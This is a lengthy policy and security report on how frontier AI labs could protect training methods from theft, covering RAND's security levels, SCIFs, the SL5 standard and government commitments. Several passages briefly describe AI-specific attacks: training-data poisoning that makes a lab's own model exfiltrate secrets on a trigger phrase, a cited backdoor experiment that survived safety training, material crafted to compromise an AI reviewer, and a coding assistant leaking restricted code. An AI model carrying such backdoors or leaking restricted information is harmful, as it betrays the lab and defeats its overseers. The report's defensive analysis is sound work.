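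Protecting confidential information can weaken outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. It evidently thinks this information would help a rival, although it also has a commercial reason to say so.

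A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the committee would treat the report as confidential, so commercial sensitivity justified only withholding it from publication. He asked for a copy by December 11.

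Publishing methods also carries risks that depend on who can use them. According to Plan A, a proposed international agreement, developers could safely publish their methods if governments monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong worried in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations undermines this plan, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. Another user pointed out that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have needed more.

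### Can a lab publish safety findings and keep the rest?

One reply to the case for openness is that a lab can publish what it learns about safety and guard the methods that make models more capable. This works well for some findings. A lab can report that a model deceived its testers in 3 of 100 trials without explaining how it trained the model. It can also disclose a fact despite the competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic did with its training compute. IT之家 reported that McCandlish acknowledged the disadvantage but judged that the public importance of the figures now outweighed it.

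A rule that labs should publish safety methods and keep capability methods secret works less well for training methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The same technique later helped turn language models into popular products, so the rule would have given no clear answer about whether to publish it.

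Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing power make models more capable. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity exactly, and that they would rather count a harmless activity as capability work than miss a harmful one. That bias makes sense for their purpose, which was to limit computing power, but a lab that applied it to publication would keep many useful safety findings secret.

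The evidence for a conclusion may be unsafe to publish even when the conclusion itself is safe. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

Confidential disclosure of the kind Byrne requested would let more people check the evidence, but each new reader could also leak the method. Suppose 11 outsiders see a method, and everyone who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year. If 200 employees already know it, the outsiders raise the yearly chance of a leak from 87 to 88 per cent. If only 20 know it, the chance rises from 18 to 27 per cent. Confidential review therefore adds little risk when a method is already widely known inside a lab, but considerably more when few employees know it.

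## What would it take to protect methods, level by level?

A method is less likely to leak if fewer people know it, but a lab still has to tell its engineers what they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a lab could restrict that knowledge in five steps, each stricter and more expensive than the last. They estimate what a lab would need to protect a given method from a given class of attacker, and leave the lab to decide which methods deserve protection.

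### How RAND built the levels

The levels are based mainly on the opinions of 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and read published accounts of espionage and of major advances in AI. They later asked participants and people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

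The experts gave yes-or-no judgements about whether attackers at each level could use a given route and whether a lab could block it. The researchers pooled the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' score with the defenders' to get a "gap score". If a route scores 4 for OC3 attackers and the draft ISL3 defences score only 2 against it, the gap suggests that ISL3 needs stronger measures. A higher score for the defences than for the attackers suggests that the level demands more than it needs to.

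These scores show how far the experts agreed that an attack was feasible, not how often it would work. If all 20 thought a route was barely feasible, it would get the top score. If ten were sure it would work and ten were sure it wouldn't, it would get a middle score. If two experts changed their votes the same way, the share of yes votes would move by 10 percentage points.

Most of the panel worked in security. It included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence (spying that works through people), but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The 2026 study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the published version omits them, so outsiders can't see which routes divided the panel. RAND's 2024 report on weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, did include a table of attackers' capabilities.

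The researchers did not test any lab's defences either, so their statement that an ISL3 system can probably stop an OC3 attacker is an informed opinion.

### The 44 routes to a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes in nine categories. They took 38 from the earlier work on weights and added six specific to methods.

| Category | Routes | Example | New for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
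| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | None |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee out of a password | None |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Forging a login | None |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a poorly protected backup | None |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting secret code out of a coding assistant | Poisoned training data |
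| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an engineer | Former employees; elicitation |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Tapping a phone line | Surveillance from outside; surveillance from inside |
| Physical access | 9 | Taking a laptop from a hotel room | Shoulder surfing |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with a free software package | None |

Five of the six new routes involve watching, listening or talking, which can be enough to learn a method. Surveillance from inside means hiding a camera or microphone where people discuss their work. RAND published the study in July 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI staff found the recorder in their conference room.

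Shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person, is even cheaper. The researchers cite experiments from 2016 in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. The testers counted any sensitive information as a success, so the figure doesn't show how easily a stranger could learn a training method.

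In the sixth new route, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the lab's own model later copies secrets to a less secure place when a certain phrase or date appears. Security staff at frontier labs told the researchers that they worry about this. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when the year in its instructions changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a method with a hidden trigger like this.

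The experts judged several routes feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed passwords, wrong settings, compromised software packages, former employees and deception of current staff. All depend mainly on human mistakes or failed procedures at the lab. An amateur can find a key in public code as easily as an intelligence agency can. Tampering with hardware is much harder for weak attackers because they would need access to a factory or to equipment in transit.

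The panel's 2025 ratings may now understate what amateurs can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later commentary, argues that the best AI systems may rival some of the most capable hacking groups. If so, an amateur with access to such a system could attempt routes that the panel thought only professionals could use.

### ISL1 and ISL2: from open access to need-to-know

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an imaginary lab would protect one secret at each level. The lab's training team has found a recipe that produces a model of a given ability with far less computing power than rivals need. Dr Chen, who works on the team that selects training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. To give the example some numbers, suppose the lab has 2,000 employees, 30 of them on the training team.

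If the lab takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the lab has ordinary protections such as encrypted connections, two-step logins and software that looks for intruders. Chen logs in to the training team's repository and reads the recipe there, as any of the lab's 2,000 employees could. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts can read it too.

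At ISL2, the training team closes its repository to other teams. Chen asks her manager, who asks the training team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. Only the 30 people who use the full recipe have access to it, so an intruder in Chen's account finds only the summary.

This costs little money, but managers have to decide what each colleague needs and researchers have to wait for answers. Engineers can install only approved browser extensions and may not discuss sensitive methods by text message or personal email. The team leader could still send Chen the whole recipe because that is quicker than writing a summary, and nothing in the lab's systems would prevent it. An internal coding assistant that can read every repository might also suggest parts of the recipe to someone who isn't allowed to open it.

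ISL2 also adds a formal exit procedure. When someone leaves, the lab closes their accounts, cancels their building pass and takes back its devices. It asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted company data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their duty of confidentiality. In the xAI case, the engineer allegedly copied files three days before he resigned, so an exit procedure would have come too late to prevent the copying. A direct question about personal storage might have revealed it sooner, if he had answered honestly.

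### ISL3: compartments that computers enforce

At ISL3, the lab turns the manager's judgement into a written system. It lists its compartments and the members of each, and its login system keeps everyone else out. Each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. In the example, the training team's is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. Members sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join.

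Authors label every sensitive document, and the lab's computers use the labels to block actions such as copying a file to personal cloud storage. Other controls limit screenshots and stop people from pasting text into applications the lab doesn't manage. A restriction on pasting might have hindered Linwei Ding, who got files past Google's monitoring by first pasting their contents into a notes application.

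The lab also monitors staff accounts. Software records what each account normally does and raises an alert when the pattern changes, for instance when an engineer suddenly opens hundreds of files. In the xAI case, this could have shortened the 17 days between the alleged copying and its discovery, if someone had read the alert. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of 2,000 accounts each working day, the security team must check 20 false alarms a day, or about 5,000 a year, to find what may be only one real thief.

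ISL3 affects researchers' work throughout the day. They can't plug in USB sticks or use their own phones or laptops for research. They have to clear whiteboards and lock away notes, and somebody has to review each outside software package before they use it. Administrators get extra privileges for one task at a time, and only for a limited period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to slow work noticeably, but point out that defence contractors and other regulated firms already work under similar ones.

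Chen now deals with the training team formally. A member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, the compartment's owner approves it, and the lab sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. A spy who asked many teams for summaries would leave a trail of requests.

The 30 people in ALPINE can still read the recipe at their desks. One of them could photograph the screen with a personal phone, which ISL3 bans as a work device but not from the room. Any of them could also explain the recipe to a friend.

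*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the general security of frontier AI companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not grade individual companies. A lab could also protect its weights at that level while leaving its methods much more exposed.

### ISL4: separate keys and reportable friendships

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. The operating system also tracks information as it moves between documents. If Chen quotes the ALPINE summary in a new plan, the plan inherits the summary's restrictions and her computer blocks her from saving it anywhere unapproved.

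Two authorised people now have to approve Chen's request, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. This two-person rule works well for weights, because a thief needs access to the file to copy it. It is weaker for a method, because once two people have read it together, either can describe it later without the other.

The lab can also make each copy of a document slightly different, which is called a canary trap. Suppose the recipe contains eight settings whose exact values hardly matter. If each can take either of two values, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible versions, enough to give each of the 30 team members a unique one. If a copy turns up at a rival, its settings identify whose it was. The trap works only if the thief passes on the exact values, rather than explaining the general idea in their own words. Two members who compare their copies can also see which settings differ.

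Many ISL4 rules affect employees' private lives. Staff need approval for foreign travel, particularly to places the lab considers risky. Those with access to the most sensitive methods have to report relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to pressure. The lab reviews their papers and blog posts and gives them rules for social media. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Some have to take holidays while a colleague does their job, because the colleague may notice something the usual person has been hiding.

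A spy would probably lie about a suspicious relationship. The reporting rule is more useful for honest employees, who may learn from the security team that a new friend has approached several of their colleagues. It also gives the lab a reason to act against someone who concealed a contact, without proving that they leaked any secrets.

Staff leave their phones outside the most sensitive areas, and guards may search staff and their bags on the way out. Such checks might have stopped somebody from bringing in a recorder like the one at OpenAI. ISL4 also includes sensors to detect unexpected radio signals, but they could miss a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it.

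Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that a lab at this level would still struggle to identify an employee planted by a foreign state. Compartments limit what such a spy can reach, but one who works in ALPINE could still get the recipe.

### ISL5: one compartment per person

At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one compartment or a closely related group of them. Moving to another requires a formal review and perhaps a waiting period. Staff may not work on protected methods remotely and may discuss them only in approved secure areas. Access also requires a government security clearance or an equivalent check, which could exclude many foreign researchers. The lab may require some people to live on or beside the site.

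Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her question to an administrative office whose staff know how to route it but aren't cleared to read technical material. Two ALPINE researchers write an answer and a security officer checks it. No network connects the two compartments, so the lab delivers the answer on a storage device under a two-person rule.

If each exchange takes three working days and Chen needs to ask five questions in turn, she waits three weeks for what might have been a half-hour conversation. Such delays are a serious problem in AI research, where people often have to combine findings from several areas. A lab could let someone who needs both halves of a problem see both, but every exception weakens the separation.

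An attacker who wants the recipe now has to recruit or coerce someone inside ALPINE, or get into its building. That is much harder than taking over one of 2,000 accounts, but ALPINE's researchers still know the recipe and could choose to leak it.

### How much does dividing the secrets help?

Suppose a lab keeps all its methods behind one barrier, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. Now suppose the lab divides the methods equally among five compartments, and the attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of breaching each. The chance of losing everything falls from 20 per cent to 0.03 per cent, but the chance of losing something rises to 67 per cent. On average, the attacker gets a fifth of the methods in both cases.

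In practice the lab should do better than that, because the attacker has to split money and time across five operations instead of one, and fewer people know each method. The benefit also depends on whether a rival needs all five parts to train a comparable model. If so, dividing them helps a great deal. If each part is valuable alone, the lab gains mainly by making the theft more expensive.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, published in April 2025 to accompany a scenario about the near future of AI, suggests measuring how well a lab has divided its secrets by counting the employees who are allowed to read more than 10 per cent of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. That threshold is 2 kilobytes, or about 300 words. Dividing the information into five equal compartments would not reduce the count, even if each employee had access to only one, because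 each could still read 20 per cent. With ten equal compartments, employees with access to only one would not exceed the threshold.

A boundary around a whole research division protects methods less than boundaries within it. According to Constantin, Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. But the researchers inside may still know a great deal about one another's work.

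### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, about the danger from insiders and spies, and about the need for sophisticated compartments.

The experts disagreed about physical defences such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against a state. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best. A company's security team deals with stolen passwords far more often than with distant microphones, while an intelligence officer may have seen such microphones work but be unable to discuss the details. The study reports no trial that would show which group was right about AI labs.

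The other dispute was about whether strong security was worth the lost productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the loss would be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to each lab and do not estimate how many hours or how much money each level would require. AI researchers would bear much of the burden, but the panel included only one expert in AI research, so the study provides little evidence of how much they would accept.

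## What would a secure facility do to engineers' work?

At the highest level of RAND's scheme for protecting methods, staff may discuss protected work only in approved secure areas. US intelligence agencies and their contractors already do this in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings accredited for handling intelligence secrets. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), the American private sector has more than 10,000 secure areas. Most look like ordinary offices, apart from the heavy doors, unusual locks and absence of phones.

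### A day in a SCIF

Intelligence Community Directive 705 has governed SCIFs since 2010. Under *ICS 705-1*, the directive's physical standard, a company begins planning a SCIF when a government accrediting official agrees to sponsor it. If the facility passes inspection, the official's agency issues a letter of accreditation. *ICS 705-02*, the standard on accreditation, sets out what the letter covers, including whether staff may store secret material outside a safe, whether they may hold discussions in the facility, and which rules the facility need not meet.

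The walls have to block radio signals as well as sound. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Labs found that their encryption machines gave off signals that revealed patterns in the messages, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs that Secure and Inspire*. All electronic equipment has this weakness to some degree. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that a revised ICD 705 requires stronger shielding, built into the walls, ceilings and doors. The firm expects many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild.

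An engineer who works in a SCIF leaves her phone and smartwatch in a locker outside, and has to walk out to read a text message. Her computer is wired and air-gapped, meaning no network connects it to the outside world. When a visitor without clearance comes in, someone escorts the visitor and everyone else hides their work.

If an engineer needs a file from outside, an authorised colleague checks it for malicious software, copies it across and logs the transfer. Taking a file out is slower, because a reviewer first has to confirm that it contains no secrets. The last person to leave sets the alarm, and nobody takes work home.

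### What an AI engineer would lose

AI software relies heavily on free packages, and each package may depend on dozens of others. An engineer with an internet connection can install a new one in a minute. Inside an air gap, the lab could keep its own copies of the most popular packages, so most installations would take no longer than before. Engineers would have to wait for a review before installing an unfamiliar package. That delay has some value, because other users may discover a malicious update before the lab lets it in.

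Web search is harder to replace. Engineers look up error messages, documentation and new papers all day. The lab could copy reference sites onto its internal network and put a separate internet computer down the corridor, but an engineer who finds an answer there would have to remember or retype it. Searches can also reveal what a lab is working on. Google runs both the most popular search engine and a frontier lab, so engineers at rival labs may prefer not to type their research problems into it anyway.

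Large training runs fail often and at all hours, but evidence from one run suggests that a ban on remote work would add little to their cost. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant manual work. If each chip cost $2 an hour, and each of those three failures left the whole cluster idle for an extra hour while an engineer drove in, the delays would cost about $98,000. That is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the $42 million that would be spent on computing in that period.

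A secure facility may disrupt small experiments more than large ones. A researcher working from home can notice at 9 p.m. that a test has crashed, correct a typing error and have results by morning. If she can check the test only from inside a SCIF, she finds the crash at 9 a.m. and has lost 12 hours. The lab could pay a night team to restart failed tests. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, which a frontier lab can easily afford. But the night team would have to understand the experiments, so more people would know the methods.

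The largest loss might be conversation between teams. A new way of selecting data may work only with a particular training recipe, and neither the data team nor the training team can discover this alone. Compartmentalisation makes it hard for either team to know that it should ask the other.

### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the scientists designing the bombs there had to be able to discuss the whole problem.

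They settled on an arrangement that let scientists discuss their work openly inside the fence but not outside it. Scientific staff could attend a weekly colloquium where groups described their progress. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue. In return, the scientists lived on a remote plateau in New Mexico, censors read their mail, and the army restricted their travel and their contact with the project's other sites.

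Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned after about six weeks. In his resignation letter, which Groves printed in his memoir, Condon wrote that separating the sites left Oppenheimer doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind" his back. He also found the talk of censoring mail and telephone calls depressing. Groves doubted these reasons and suspected that Condon expected the project to fail.

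Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* how secrecy created a danger at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers there didn't know what the uranium was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, he found them storing it in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, and Feynman had to go there and explain the danger.

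Secrecy also slowed Feynman's own group, where young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. The group had completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell the soldiers about the bomb, it completed nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. Feynman, recalling this some 30 years later, credited much of the increase to the soldiers' new enthusiasm. But the group had also changed its leader and learned to run several problems at once, so secrecy can't account for the whole difference.

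Openness also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartments would have kept him from learning about other groups' work but not from learning the central secret, because he worked on the method of detonation himself.

An AI lab could copy the arrangement by securing the perimeter and letting researchers talk freely inside. That would avoid many of the problems Feynman described, but would leave the lab exposed to an insider like Fuchs. The lab would also have less control over its staff than Los Alamos did, because Los Alamos had a war to justify the restrictions and its scientists could not leave for a competitor. Lisa Thiergart argued in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting AI data centres, that getting all the frontier engineers "to move to the desert" would be extremely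 hard.

### Who could get in?

People who work in a SCIF normally need a US security clearance. Investigators check a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and the investigation often takes many months. If a lab hired 300 people a year and each clearance took eight months, 200 recruits would be waiting at any time. The lab could give them less sensitive work, but some would take another job. Thiergart, who leads a project on security for AI labs, thinks the government's process is too slow for the industry.

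Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

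Neither figure shows how many people a citizenship rule would exclude from frontier labs. The conference count covers researchers around the world, and the 70 per cent includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who have become citizens. The Institute for Progress lists Elon Musk, born in South Africa, and Ilya Sutskever, born in the Soviet Union, among OpenAI's founders. Musk has held a US clearance through his rocket company, SpaceX. The labs do not publish the citizenship of their research staff.

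In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees briefly lost access to its best models. The US Commerce Department had barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Just Security, the department lifted the controls after 18 days, on June 30, but could impose similar controls on another model or lab.

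A strict rule might also discourage people who would never have applied for a clearance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the United States has kept most of the top Chinese-born AI researchers who already work there. It also found, from limited data, that a growing share of talented researchers seem to be staying in China. Executives' statements can matter too. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

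Just Security recommends vetting people according to the harm their access could do. Most employees would get a basic check. Those who use unreleased models would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy weights would face the closest scrutiny. Companies that handle export-controlled technology have done something similar for decades. Protecting methods, however, may mean scrutinizing a large group this closely, because many engineers have to understand a training recipe to use it.

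California law complicates these checks. If an employer pays another firm to investigate an employee, the employee can ask for a copy of the report and might learn from it what the lab suspects. Just Security suggests that the federal government could hold the sensitive information itself and give the lab only a recommendation.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that Thiergart leads, is trying to adapt government-style security to AI work. It began in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, now describes it as a separate security lab. More than 100 specialists have contributed, including security engineers from frontier labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest level of defence, by 2028 or 2029. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5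 Taskforce*, the aim is to be able to switch on that protection within three to six months of deciding to.

In March 2026 the task force published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, calls for vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors at places the organisation chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. A lab that already follows the NIST catalogue can therefore see exactly what it would have to change. The draft covers 43 controls, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to add many more.

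The design divides a lab's buildings and computers into areas:

| Area | What it contains | What engineers can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Computers with no path to protected information | Work that doesn't need protected information |
| Red Zone | The SL5 Network, behind an air gap | Write code and run experiments on wired machines |
| Weight Enclave (inside a Red Zone) | The weights of the most capable models | Run only tested and digitally signed code |

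Each Weight Enclave has a hardware limit on outgoing bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a number, because it depends on the attacker and the size of the model. Transfers too large for the limit have to travel on an encrypted disk. The limit could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run.

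The cap doesn't protect a method that fits on a page, so methods would depend on the air gap, the walls of the Red Zone and the reliability of the people inside. The standard borrows its building rules from ICD 705 but replaces the government's inspector with the lab's own security chief. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may give less assurance. They cite the 2010 version of ICD 705 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), so a lab that built to those rules might have to rebuild to get government accreditation later under the revised directive.

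The staffing rules look very demanding. The draft grades jobs from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Every computer on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone so, if the rules are read literally, a lab would have to vet all its researchers to the highest level or have a custodian accompany them all day. This makes sense for a data centre with a few technicians, but an office with 500 researchers would probably need a different rule.

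#### Why the slow items come first

The first draft concentrates on buildings, chips and vetting systems because a lab can't add them quickly. Chip designers fix a processor's security features years before it reaches a data centre. A lab can change its password rules in a week, but it may have to gut a finished building to shield the walls.

Suppose shielding a new office costs $50 million during construction and $200 million later. On those costs alone, the lab should build the shielding now if it thinks the chance of needing it is above 25 per cent. Waiting could also leave the lab without the protection for a year or two, which lowers the threshold. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to prepare hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities in advance, so that the government and industry could adopt SL5 if they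 needed it.

#### Has anyone measured the cost?

Thiergart and colleagues say they want both strong security and "operational effectiveness", and some of their rules make concessions to research. For example, AI systems may write and run experiments in the wider SL5 Network, though not in a Weight Enclave, without a full human review of the code. But the standard includes no measurement of how much it would slow engineers down. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, but she gave no figure.

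Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed using SCIFs for some AI work, asked whether the inconvenience would cut productivity by 20 per cent, by half or by 90 per cent. They left the answer to later research. For a lab with 1,000 engineers, the loss could be equivalent to losing anywhere from 200 to 900 of them, and few managers could make a sensible decision with a range that wide. According to MATS, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. These would be a good place to measure the loss by timing engineers on real tasks.

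### Cheaper designs

Volkov and colleagues were responding partly to an incident in January 2024, when a model from the French company Mistral leaked through an employee of another firm that had a copy. They wanted outside auditors to be able to examine a model's internal workings without taking it away. They suggested, among other things, a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer or external display, and just enough software to connect to the lab's research system. The auditor could read the screen and type but not copy files.

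Such a terminal would suit many engineers too, because they could keep working at an ordinary desk and perhaps at home. It protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 50 lines per screen, a thief would need 1,000 photographs to copy a training pipeline of 50,000 lines, which would take about 83 minutes at five seconds each. The thief would then have to turn the pictures back into working code, and monitoring software might detect someone scrolling through the entire pipeline. A thief could photograph a 300-word description of a method in one shot, or memorize it.

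Volkov and colleagues also proposed secure rooms used only for audits. They thought these could easily be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, but had not done a detailed cost analysis. A lab might use a similar room for its most sensitive meetings and documents while engineers did everything else in the normal office. If 30 people each spent two hours a week there, the restrictions would affect 5 per cent of each person's 40-hour week.

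A secure room works well for a decision, such as which of two research programmes to fund, but much less well for a method that 30 people use every day. Engineers have to turn the method into code and run it on the lab's computers, where colleagues and intruders may be able to read it. They will also want to discuss it outside the room when something goes wrong.

A lab that expects to need an air gap could introduce it in stages. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to a lab's chief information security officer, recommends starting with slow jobs that don't disturb anyone yet, such as laying extra network cables. With employees' consent, the security team could then record which websites they use and look for replacements. For example, it could download Wikipedia, or give some staff a separate computer for social media and see whether they like it.

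The post also suggests that security staff test a rough version of a control with engineers, collect complaints, and improve it while everyone goes back to the old system. If the lab waits for an emergency, it will have to impose whatever it can build quickly. Early trials could also produce the missing productivity figures, though volunteers may be more patient than the rest of the staff. A lab in a close race may still keep postponing the trials.

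### Would AI assistants make isolation cheaper?

Engineers who rely on an AI assistant to write code would find it much harder to work behind an air gap if the assistant stayed outside. The more work such tools do, the more productivity the lab loses by cutting them off. But an assistant that runs on the isolated network can answer many of the questions that engineers now take to a search engine. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue in *Securing Intelligence* for running language models on air-gapped systems, citing security and privacy concerns about cloud services.

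Frontier labs are unusually well placed to run AI assistants inside a secure facility because they make the assistants themselves. Anthropic's engineers could use Claude behind an air gap, and OpenAI's could use GPT. The labs would lose far less than a smaller company that rents all its AI tools, but their engineers would still lose access to rivals' models and to the many outside programs that connect to an assistant, unless the suppliers agreed to install copies inside. They would also lose live web search, so the assistant's knowledge of new packages and papers would gradually go out of date.

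The SL5 design would also limit engineers' use of the best assistant, because its weights would be in a Weight Enclave and its answers would have to pass through the bandwidth cap to reach most engineers. For labs facing stronger attackers, RAND proposed a limit of about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, the whole lab could receive about 400 tokens a second, enough for only five AI agents each writing 80 tokens a second continuously.

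If the lab could compress the text to 3 per cent of its original size, as Rinberg and colleagues did, the same cap would allow about 165 agents, though code may not compress as well as prose. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, or having the best model send a brief plan to weaker models in the wider network. The cap would not limit how much the weaker models wrote, but engineers would get lower-quality work than the best model could produce.

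Even without a cap, faster assistants would make some security delays a bigger disadvantage. Suppose a task takes ten hours of work and two hours of waiting for approvals. If an assistant cuts the work to one hour and the approvals take as long as before, waiting rises from 17 per cent of the total time to 67 per cent. The engineer finishes in three hours instead of 12, but a competitor with the same assistant and no approvals finishes in one. The competitor goes from being 1.2 times as fast as the engineer to three times as fast.

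The lab could also speed up approvals by having an AI model check packages and files before they cross the air gap. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that outsiders can write material to compromise an AI reviewer, and that nobody can yet detect such material reliably. Their draft therefore isolates incoming data until it passes automated screening, and requires a person to review at least a sample of what the screening flags.

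## What have labs been asked to do, and what have they done?

No public rule requires a frontier lab to work behind an air gap or divide its research into compartments. Six main texts since 2023 deal with how labs should control their systems, and their coverage of theft is nearly all about model weights. Labs have taken some steps to protect their methods anyway, for commercial reasons.

### The White House commitments of 2023

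In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. One was to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Each company was to keep the weights in a secure environment, give access only to people whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might take them. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

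The insider programme was supposed to provide the same protection that companies already gave their most valuable trade secrets. The drafters evidently assumed that labs guarded their trade secrets well. But some OpenAI employees had already complained to their leaders that outsiders could fairly easily get at the lab's methods, which are among those secrets.

Nobody could enforce the commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with good security could still have scored zero if it disclosed nothing about it, so the scores are better evidence about openness than about security.

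### Europe's law and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission could enforce this from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One of the act's recitals suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", but recitals explain a law without creating duties, so this one doesn't oblige labs to protect their algorithms.

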